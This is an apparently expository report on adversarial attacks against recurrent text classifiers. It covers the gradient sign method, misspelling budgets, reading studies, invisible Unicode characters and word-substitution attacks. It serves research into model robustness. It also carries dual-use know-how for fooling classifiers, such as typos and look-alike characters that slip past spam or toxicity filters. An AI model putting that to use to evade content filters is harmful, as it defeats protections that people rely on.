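# Adversarial examples for recurrent text models: why they are harder to craft than for image classifiers, and what misspellings can achieve

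## Background on adversarial examples and recurrent networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake, while a person would still give the original answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it a wrong label. Text models have the same weakness. This report deals mainly with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word or one letter at a time. Text models are harder to attack than image classifiers because even the smallest change to a sentence, a single letter, is visible to a reader. Misspellings are the obvious thing to try, since people can read most of them without trouble.

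Researchers have known since at least 2004 that inputs can be manipulated to cause misclassification, according to *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019). Work on adversarial examples for deep networks began about a decade later, with images, and most of the vocabulary and methods come from that image research.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) set the search up as an optimisation problem. Take an image x with m pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a classifier f, and a label l that the attacker wants the classifier to output. The task is to find the smallest perturbation r, meaning the smallest change to the original input, that produces that label and leaves a valid image:

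minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of r. An exact solution usually can't be computed for a neural network, so the paper approximated it. It minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l (the number that training is designed to reduce), and searched over different values of the weight.

A targeted attack tries to make the model output a chosen label. An untargeted attack only needs to change the output, so its condition is f(x + r) ≠ f(x). With two classes, the two kinds of attack are equivalent, because any change from "positive" must be to "negative", and vice versa.

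Many attacks instead fix a perturbation budget ε, the limit on the size of the change, and look for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks on text, uses this form. Both versions of the formula account for human judgement only through how they measure the size of the change. If no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, people will judge the picture the same way, so the attacker doesn't need to ask anyone. Text has no ready-made measure of this kind.

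Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. One black-box strategy is to collect the target's answers to many queries, train a substitute model on them, and run a white-box attack on the substitute. This often works because an input that causes an error in one model frequently causes one in another, a property called transfer.

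### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search with a single formula. J(θ, x, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x with correct answer y. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to θ and changes θ to lower the loss. The attacker also uses backpropagation, but computes the gradient with respect to x and changes x to raise the loss.

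For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · g, where g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The product η · g is a sum with one term ηᵢgᵢ per pixel value. Suppose the budget lets each value move by at most ε, up or down. The terms then do not compete with each other, and each is largest when ηᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

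x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The perturbation uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by as much as one with a large gradient. The attack requires only one backward pass.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4% with a shift of 0.25 per pixel. This shift is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, on a photograph from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled pictures. That shift was equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

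Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ)), where α is a step smaller than the full budget and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because the gradient at the original image becomes less reliable as the input moves away from it. Attackers usually start from random points within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 such points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely find an example with a much higher loss. The evidence is empirical and does not rule out rare exceptions, but it has made the method a standard test for image models.

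### Why tiny shifts add up

A linear model shows how small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in the output. Its score is the dot product w · x of a weight vector w and the input x. Shifting each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals εmn for n input values and a mean absolute weight m.

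Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, worked with ImageNet classifiers that take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, such a picture has 150,528 numbers. Let each move by 1/255, one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and let the mean absolute weight be 0.01. The score then moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

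No pixel changes visibly, but if the score is the log-odds of a two-class model, shifting it by 5.9 can change 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. With all weights at magnitude 0.01, the typical change in the score is about 0.015, roughly 390 times smaller than the change from the chosen signs. The attack therefore depends on having very many input values and being free to set the direction of each one separately, neither of which is possible for a writer who changes three letters in a sentence.

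It is less certain whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers deliberately build networks to behave in nearly linear ways so that they are easier to train. Their examples included the LSTM, the recurrent network described below. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each. The straight line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many such regions, and typically crossed them more densely than a line in a random direction did. This is evidence against the claim that the network is linear around the image, but the sign method can still work as an attack because it only needs the loss to rise overall along the line.

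### Pixels are discrete too

Digital images are discrete, like text, because an image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks on images treat these values as real numbers during the computation and round them at the end.

Rounding weakens an attack more when the perturbation is smaller. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding slightly degrades an attack and rarely matters for the sign method at a shift of 0.1, about 25 steps of the scale, but that it does matter for attacks that make much smaller changes. In the survey by Bu and colleagues, however, 14 of the 20 open-source attack tools tested lost some of their success when the perturbed images were converted back to valid files, and for some the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. Of the affected tools, only the sign method could avoid the loss entirely through its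 settings. If ε is a whole number of steps, every shifted value is already on the scale and needs no rounding. The shift of 1/255 in the worked example is exactly one step.

Discrete inputs alone do not protect a model. An attacker can change a pixel in an image to the next allowed value, which is always close to the original and looks the same to a person. There is no such guarantee when replacing a word with the next one in a dictionary.

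### How well defended image classifiers hold up

Image classifiers have become harder to fool since 2014, mostly through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the usual score is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change it can find. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% on ImageNet by enlarging the models and adding synthetic training images, but that classifier still mislabels more than a quarter of the images under attack.

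The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust ImageNet model on the public leaderboard RobustBench labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the robust model's accuracy drops to 62.12%.

Even in image classification, where robustness has been studied longest, making a model resist small pixel changes does not make it classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with an individual participant's choice about half the time, which is chance, while the majority of the other participants agreed with that choice in 85% to 87% of cases.

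### Recurrent networks

The image classifiers above take a picture of fixed size, all at once. Sentences vary in length, and the order of the words matters. A recurrent network handles both by reading the sequence step by step and carrying a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next:

h(t) = φ(W · h(t−1) + U · x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t−1) is the state from the previous step, W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and φ is a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so one set of parameters works for a sequence of any length. Another set of weights turns the state into an output, either once at the end or after every step.

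The weak point of this design is that the influence of early inputs can fade quickly. In a network whose state is a single number, with W = 0.5, U = 1 and b = 0, an input of 1 followed by zeros first sets the state to 0.76. The state then falls to 0.36, to 0.18, and to about 0.001 by the tenth step. Training is also difficult because gradients that pass back through many steps shrink towards zero or, with larger weights, grow extremely large.

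The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was designed to address this problem. It adds a memory cell alongside the hidden state and three gates that control the cell, each producing numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the cell's old content stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the content stays almost unchanged over many steps, so a "not" early in a sentence can still affect the classification at the end. The gated recurrent unit is a simpler variant with two gates.

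An attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. To compute it for a recurrent network, the attacker can unroll the network, writing it out as one layer per time step. This removes the loop from each state to the next, so the ordinary backward pass applies. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that the fast gradient sign method works on recurrent networks without modification, provided that the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, but text inputs are discrete.

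### Reading language and predicting signals

Recurrent networks are used to classify text and to translate it. The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked is a typical small example. An LSTM reads the review word by word, a pooling layer averages its outputs across all the steps, and a final layer turns the average into the probabilities that the review is positive or negative. After training on about 2,000 reviews, the classifier labeled 78.21% of unseen reviews correctly. A translator of the same era uses two recurrent networks, an encoder that compresses the source sentence into a vector and a decoder that produces the translation from that vector one piece at a time. Later versions added attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every source position instead of a single vector.

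The same equation also applies to regression on signals. A dynamics model takes past inputs to a system, such as the commands sent to a motor, and predicts how the system's state or output will evolve. Its inputs and outputs are real numbers, and training minimises the squared distance between prediction and measurement. Papernot and colleagues built a small model of this general kind on synthetic data, with five input values and three output values at each of ten steps.

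Such a model has no label to flip, so the definition of an adversarial example has to change a little. They ask for the smallest perturbation z that brings the output within a tolerance Δ of a sequence y* of the attacker's choosing:

minimise ‖z‖ subject to ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

Dynamics models are a useful comparison because they are also recurrent but take continuous rather than discrete inputs. If an attack that is difficult on text works easily on a motor signal, recurrence was not the cause of the difficulty.

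### How text becomes numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text model must first convert its input into numbers. In a word-level model, the developer fixes a vocabulary, the list of words the model can distinguish, and gives each word an index. The simplest encoding of a word is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's index and zeros everywhere else. These vectors carry no information about meaning, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "table".

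An embedding replaces the one-hot vector with a short list of real numbers, which training adjusts so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. The review classifier uses 128 numbers per word, so a review of 71 words, about the average length in that experiment, becomes a table of 71 × 128 = 9,088 real numbers. As with the pixels of an image, each number has a gradient, but only some tables correspond to text. The vocabulary occupies about 10,000 points in a 128-dimensional space, and a small step away from one of them almost always leads to a point that represents no word.

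The review classifier has a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words and maps every other string, including rare names and most misspellings, to a single extra token for unknown words. If "terrible" is in the vocabulary and "terribel" is not, swapping two letters replaces the embedding of a strongly negative word with the one shared by all unknown words. An attacker can therefore use misspellings to remove almost any word from a word-level model's input, while a person reading the text would hardly notice the change.

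Character-level models take single letters as their units. Nearly all typed text consists of a small set of known characters, so these models have little need for an unknown-word token. A misspelling changes only one or two vectors in the sequence. But the sequences are several times longer than in word-level models, and the network has to learn from the data which strings of letters form words.

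Subword models fall between word-level and character-level models. Their vocabulary consists of frequent fragments, usually tens of thousands, so a common word stays whole while a rarer one splits, "unwatchable" perhaps into "un", "watch" and "able". A misspelled word rarely becomes unknown, but it breaks into different and often shorter fragments. For example, "terrible" stays whole, while "terribel" might split into "ter", "rib" and "el", and the model then has to interpret a film review containing "rib", a fragment unrelated to the meaning of the original word.

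## Deciding which changes to a text count as small

Anyone who tests a text model must first decide which changes the attacker may make. For images, it is enough to choose a norm, which is a formula for the size of a perturbation, and set a limit on it. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes three norms that image attacks use. L∞, which the fast gradient sign method limits, is the largest change to any one value. L₂ is the straight-line length of the whole change. L₀ is the number of values that changed, regardless of by how much.

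All three begin by subtracting the original input from the altered one, but "good" can't be subtracted from "great". Converting the words to numbers first doesn't solve the problem. Index numbers are arbitrary, so word 518 in the vocabulary has no more in common with word 517 than with word 9,000. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so every replacement would count as the same size. Distances between embeddings do vary, but Gao and colleagues point out that neighbouring words aren't guaranteed to be similar in meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can lie close together because they occur in similar contexts.

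### Four ways to measure a change

Gao and colleagues measure misspellings by edit distance, the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Artist" is one edit away from "Arxist", "Artst" and "Articst". Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "Artsit", counts as two edits, although some versions of the measure count it as one.

A second option is to count the words that changed. This is the nearest thing text has to the L₀ norm, and attacks that replace whole words usually state their budget this way. Both counts are easy to compute, and neither takes account of meaning. Here they are for three changes to the sentence "The film was not good":

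| Changed sentence | Letter edits | Words changed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flim was not good | 2 | 1 | same |
| The film was now good | 1 | 1 | reversed |
| The movie was not good | 5 | 1 | same |

The change that reverses the meaning has the smallest edit distance of the three, and the harmless synonym has the largest, though all three change the same number of words.

A third option is to try to measure meaning directly with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The attacker sets a minimum similarity and discards any altered text that falls below it. The result depends heavily on that minimum. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed this with TextFooler, an attack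 that replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler checks sentence similarity, yet it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When people rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether its changes preserved the meaning, the average was 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

Morris and colleagues then asked people which similarity thresholds would preserve meaning. Their answers set the minimum at 0.98 between sentences and 0.9 between a word and its replacement, whereas TextFooler had accepted 0.5 for words. They applied both limits, added a grammar checker, and attacked BERT, a non-recurrent language model. On IMDB film reviews, the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors) fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Removing only the sentence limit raised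 the rate to 45.0%, and removing only the word limit raised it to 87.1%. Most of the original success on those reviews therefore depended on accepting loose synonyms.

Sentence encoders also make mistakes. The similarity scores from the one in TextFooler had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. Misspellings can make these scores less reliable because the encoder has to process the altered text too. A typo that makes the classifier err may also make the encoder score a change as large when a person would consider it trivial.

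The other three measures are stand-ins for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to consult inside a search that tries thousands of candidates. People's judgements also depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because most of the words match, even when the meanings differ, so they recommend asking explicitly whether the change preserved the meaning. Readers don't always agree with the official label even on unaltered text, and participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) gave the expected label to only 88.78% of unaltered reviews.

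Because no single measure is enough, Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing summer to winter alters the meaning, "compares" breaks the grammar, and writing "5umm3r's" and garbling other letters makes the edit distance too large. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the attack. Someone who attacks with misspellings, for example, keeps the edit distance low and relies on readers to recover the original word.

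### How well people read misspelled words

In September 2003 a paragraph spread across the internet with the claim that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. It was written in scrambled words, beginning "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", and most people could read it. Matt Davis, a psycholinguist at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there and, in a commentary on the claim, pointed instead to a doctoral thesis from Nottingham.

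For *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976), Rawlinson ran about 36 experiments. Adults and children read words or passages in which some letters were shuffled or replaced with x's, sometimes with the first two and last two letters left intact. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, while the beginnings and endings of words matter as larger units. Rawlinson later recalled a fast reader who noticed only four or five errors in a full page of muddled text. Journals rejected the papers on the main findings, so the firmer evidence comes from later experiments.

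The best known of these is *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006). Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. About 40% of the words, all content words with more than four letters, had two neighbouring letters swapped. With normal spelling, the students read 255 words a minute. Swaps inside the word ("probelm") reduced that to 227, a slowing of 11%. Swaps at the end ("problme") reduced it to 189, or 26%, and swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem") to 163, or 36%. The students still answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them reported a few words they hadn't understood. The true effect of scrambling may be larger, since the short words were all intact.

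Replacing letters slows readers much more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced two internal ones ("pncblem"), tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem"), and quadrupled when the different-looking letters were at the start ("fyoblem"). Ordinary edit distance wrongly treats reordering as the larger change, because it counts a swap as two edits and a substitution as one. The experiment used heavily altered text, so an attacker who misspells one word in twenty should slow readers far less.

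Davis's commentary explains why the famous paragraph is easier to read than its rule would predict. Many of its scrambled words only swap neighbouring letters, the scrambling tends to preserve each word's sound, and the text is predictable. In the sentence about the rest of the letters being "a toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are intact. Other scrambles obey the same rule but are very hard to read, such as "magltheuansr" for "manslaughter".

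More recent work on English supports the general pattern. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) found that people aged 18 to 27 and people over 65 understood text with mixed-up letters normally but read it more slowly, and that changes to outer letters disrupted reading more. Because they told participants beforehand that some letters might be mixed up, their results provide little evidence about whether an unsuspecting reader would notice the errors.

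It is less clear whether this holds outside English. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) flashed sentences word by word to people who spoke both Hebrew and English, then asked them to reproduce what they had seen. Swapped letters had little effect in English, but in Hebrew the same people did much worse on the altered words. Velan and Frost attribute this to how the two languages organise their vocabulary. Most Hebrew words are built on a root of a few consonants, and the same consonants in another order often form a different root. Experiments in Arabic have had similar results, according to *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic*. Briefly showing "jugde" helps an English reader recognise "judge", but similar experiments in Hebrew and Arabic have consistently found no such benefit. A perturbation budget that is reasonable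 for an English film review could make a Hebrew one unreadable.

### Rules for a plausible misspelling

Researchers have turned these findings into rules about which letters an attacker may change. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) allows four character edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, inserting one, and substituting a letter from an adjacent key. The keyboard restriction keeps substitutions close to ordinary typing errors.

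All four edits keep the first and last letters unchanged, since readers depend on them most. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, apply the same restriction to their swaps, but doubt that readers need fixed outer letters to understand a text. The Durham experiment fits both positions, because its readers could still read text with swapped outer letters but took longer. So the restriction is best understood as a way to keep the reader's effort low.

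Pruthi and colleagues also exclude words of fewer than four letters and very common words such as "the" and "with". A three-letter word has only one internal letter, so there is nothing to swap it with, and changing that letter often produces another word. Common words show the grammatical structure of a sentence and help the reader guess a damaged word nearby. In film reviews, the length limit also helps by protecting "not".

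Another rule is to reject any edit that produces a different real word. Swapping two internal letters turns "united" into "untied" and "casual" into "causal", with no sign to the reader that anything is wrong. Warrington and colleagues excluded such swaps from their reading materials, but not every attack does. Pruthi and colleagues note that some of their edits turn one vocabulary word into another, though more often the result is an unknown word. A tester who skips this check will blame the model for some errors that a person would also make.

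The rules describe artificial typos, which differ from real spelling mistakes. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) surveyed the field in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* and found no agreed definition of a misspelling. Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from French Wikipedia edits, where most corrections concerned accents, verb endings and mix-ups between words that sound the same. The ban on real words excludes these mix-ups, though they are very common. The keyboard restriction excludes "definately", because "a" is not near "i" on the keyboard. Yet the rules allow "terqrible", which hardly anyone would type by accident. They are a reasonable way to keep a text readable, but a model that withstands every edit they allow could still fail on ordinary bad spelling.

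### Counting the options

The rules leave an attacker with a limited menu. Take an eight-letter word with its first and last letters fixed, and allow any of the 26 letters as a replacement:

- substitutions: 6 internal letters × 25 other letters = 150
- insertions: 7 gaps × 26 letters = 182
- swaps of neighbouring internal letters: 5
- deletions: 6

That makes 343 single edits. A few give the same string, because doubling a letter looks the same whether the copy goes before or after the original, so a word without double letters has 337 distinct misspellings. The keyboard restriction would cut the substitutions from 150 to 36 at most, since no letter has more than six neighbouring letters.

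A text with twenty such words has 20 × 343 = 6,860 versions with one edit. Editing two words once each gives about 22 million versions (190 pairs of words × 343² combinations of edits), and editing three gives about 46 billion. A model that classifies 1,000 texts a second would take seven seconds to check all the one-edit versions, about six hours for the two-edit versions, and almost a year and a half for the three-edit versions. Swaps, the edits that readers handle best, account for only 100 of the one-edit versions and 4,750 of the two-edit versions.

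An attacker can change an image in far more ways than a text. In the 224 × 224 picture from the earlier calculation, each of the 150,528 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives 3 to the power of 150,528 pictures, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Nearly all of them look identical to the original, and the attacker can use the gradient instead of searching through them. Two misspellings have only two effects to add up, so each has to be large.

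Having so few possible changes does help a tester, who can try all 6,860 one-edit versions of a text and know for certain whether any of them fools the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore exact for a one-edit budget. Images have too many allowed versions to test this way.

### Whether a visible change can be adversarial

All of these edits are visible. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about what should count as an adversarial example in text. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider an altered text a relevant threat only if people still understand it as before and also believe that a person wrote it unaided. They left character edits out of their study partly because readers detect them easily and a spelling checker can often reverse them. Word replacements were conspicuous too, with participants judging 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer.

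The strict view requires both that a person would still give the original answer and that nobody suspects anything. The first requirement is the definition used here, and a visible typo can meet it, just as the visibly altered MNIST digits do. Whether the second matters depends on who reads the text and when. Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, and by the time the recipient notices the typo, the message has already arrived. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone sharing an illegal copy of a document, whose readers know about the alterations and don't mind. In a forged letter from a bank, however, a misspelling may reveal the forgery.

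The first requirement is enough for testing a model. A classifier that classifies "terribel" as praise is wrong whether or not anyone noticed the swapped letters. Whether a reader would be suspicious matters when someone claims that the attack would work in practice.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

An attacker can change a text without any visible trace by changing the numeric codes in which a computer stores it. Most text uses the Unicode standard, and a font determines what each code looks like on the screen. Some codes display nothing, and others look the same as a different character, as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a" do. Unicode also has control codes that change the order in which characters appear.

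In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues used these features to attack translation systems, toxicity detectors and other language software. They call a change imperceptible if the displayed text stays the same or differs too subtly for an average reader to notice. One such change could substantially worsen the output of vulnerable models, and three were enough to make most of them useless. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) later applied the same kinds of change to program code to test how well GPT models understand it.

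These attacks resemble attacks on images only in that the person sees no difference. For the model, the change is still discrete and as abrupt as a misspelling. A look-alike letter can turn a familiar word into an unknown one or break it into different fragments, just as a typo can, and edit distance counts both as one substitution.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the software displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three, though some may show up in other programs. A developer can remove or convert many such characters before the model reads the text, but this requires some care because certain languages use them legitimately. It also doesn't stop misspellings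 made of ordinary letters.

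## Turning a gradient into a real word

After deciding which changes to allow, a tester has to find one that fools the model. The fast gradient sign method does this for an image with a single gradient. In text, the gradient only gives a direction in the embedding space, and the tester still has to find a word that lies in that direction. According to the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), Papernot and colleagues were the first to study this problem, and they attacked the film-review classifier described earlier by replacing whole words.

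### Computing the Jacobian of a recurrent network

The attacker first needs to know how strongly each word affects the output. To find out, the attacker can use the Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives that gives, for each pair of input and output values, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. To compute it, Papernot and colleagues first unrolled the network.

For the basic recurrent network introduced earlier, the derivative of the final state h(T) with respect to the input at step i is then a product:

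∂h(T)/∂x(i) = D(T) · W · D(T−1) · W · … · D(i) · U

Here D(t) is the diagonal matrix of φ's slopes at step t. Each step between the input and the end of the sequence adds another factor of D and another of W.

Take the single-number network from the background section, with W = 0.5, U = 1 and b = 0, and let it read the inputs 1, 0, 0. Its states are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 1 minus the square of its output, which gives 0.42, 0.87 and 0.97. The derivatives of the final state are therefore:

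- third input: 0.97
- second input: 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.42
- first input: 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.09

A small change to the last input has about eleven times the effect of the same change to the first. The difference is smaller in the review classifier, because its memory cells and pooling layer give even the first word a short path to the result.

Each word enters that classifier as 128 numbers, so the Jacobian has 128 derivatives per word for each output. The derivatives of one output are enough, because with two classes anything that lowers the probability of "negative" raises that of "positive". Papernot and colleagues differentiated the network's scores just before their conversion to probabilities, because those gradients are numerically more stable.

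### Choosing a replacement word

An image attack would now add a small multiple of the signs to the input. The set of valid embeddings is finite, so Papernot and colleagues searched the dictionary instead:

1. Classify the review and call the resulting label y.
2. Compute the derivatives of the score for y with respect to every word's embedding, and keep only their signs.
3. Select a word in the review.
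4. For each dictionary word z, subtract its embedding from that of the selected word and take the signs of the 128 differences. Choose the z whose signs come closest to the signs from step 2.
5. Replace the selected word with z. If the label is still y, go back to step 3.

Step 4 finds the z in the dictionary D that minimises ‖sgn(x[i] − z) − sgn(J[i, y])‖, where x[i] is the embedding of the selected word and J[i, y] holds the derivatives of the current label's score with respect to that embedding. Because x[i] − z points from the replacement to the original, a good match moves the embedding against the gradient and should lower the label's score.

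The match is usually far from perfect. If the signs of the differences were coin flips, the best of 10,000 words would agree with the Jacobian on about 86 of the 128 signs, or two thirds. Real embeddings have more structure, so the true figure may be higher or lower. The rule also ignores distance, so two words whose differences have the same signs count as equally good, even if one is ten times further away.

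The method changed the label of all 2,000 or so training reviews, replacing on average 9.18 of their 71.06 words, or about 13%. That average is more informative than the 100% success rate, because the procedure has no limit on how many words it can replace. It continues until the label changes, and an attacker who may replace every word can turn almost any review into a different one.

Both numbers come from reviews the classifier was trained on. It labelled all of those correctly but only 78.21% of unseen reviews, so it had largely memorised its training data. Papernot and colleagues don't report how the attack does on unseen reviews, where the number of words needed could be considerably higher or lower.

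The only example Papernot and colleagues print changes "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Most people would probably still read this as a complaint, though a garbled one. The classifier's mistake is partly understandable, because "excellent" is real evidence of a good review. Papernot and colleagues themselves say that the algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations. Nobody tested the altered reviews on readers, who might well be unsure what the reviewer thought after nine such insertions.

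Later work criticised the grammar too. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) attributes the errors to searching the whole vocabulary with no rule against putting an adjective where a pronoun belongs. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* attributes them to choosing at random which word to replace. Papernot and colleagues' printed algorithm does not specify how to choose that word, and they left grammar for future work.

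### The rounding problem

Another way to get from a gradient to a word is to treat the embeddings exactly like pixels. The attacker shifts them by the sign method and then rounds each one to the nearest real word. Five words in a two-dimensional embedding are enough to show what goes wrong:

| Word | Position | Offset from "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| dull | (1.0, 1.0) | |
| boring | (0.7, 1.2) | (−0.3, +0.2) |
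| slow | (1.2, 0.6) | (+0.2, −0.4) |
| dreary | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, −0.2) |
| brilliant | (4.0, 3.0) | (+3.0, +2.0) |

The review is "The film was dull", and the gradient of the loss at "dull" is positive in both coordinates, so the sign method adds ε to each. With ε = 0.1 the new point is (1.1, 1.1), and the nearest word is still "dull", so rounding undoes the attack. The same happens for every ε up to 1.3, beyond which the nearest word is "brilliant". No step size gives "boring", "slow" or "dreary", which would have kept the meaning roughly intact.

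Matching signs also selects "brilliant", the only word whose offset has two plus signs. The classifier would now label the review positive, but so would a person, so the new sentence isn't an adversarial example.

Rounding an image moves each value by at most half a step on a 256-level scale, but rounding an embedding to the nearest word can move it further than the perturbation did. The nearest word can even have the opposite meaning. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TEXTBUGGER* that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some widely used embeddings.

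Li and colleagues also measured how well rounding works, as a baseline for their own attack, which uses misspellings. They attacked an LSTM that correctly labelled 80.1% of short film reviews (32 words on average) and 90.7% of long ones (216 words). They tried both the sign method and DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly estimates the shortest way across the boundary between two labels.

| Attack on the LSTM | Success, short reviews | Words changed | Success, long reviews | Words changed |
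|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | 1.8% | 10% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Gradient sign, nearest word | 25.0% | 6.6% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| DeepFool, nearest word | 24.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 3.6% |

The gradient contains useful information, because the sign method fooled the LSTM 14 times as often as random changes on short reviews and 39 times as often on long ones. The method still failed on more than two thirds of the reviews, whereas it had fooled the simple MNIST classifier almost every time.

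An attacker can cause more errors by taking larger steps, but this changes more of the text. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) increased the step size until the attack lowered a classifier's accuracy to a chosen level, and they call the resulting text "word salad". The classifier was an LSTM that reads restaurant reviews in both directions and uses attention to weight the words. Its normal accuracy was 96.8%. They compared the altered reviews with the originals using BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which identical texts score 100. When the sign method lowered accuracy to 93.0%, the successful examples scored 34.6. At 72.7% accuracy they scored 2.7, which means almost none of the original wording was left.

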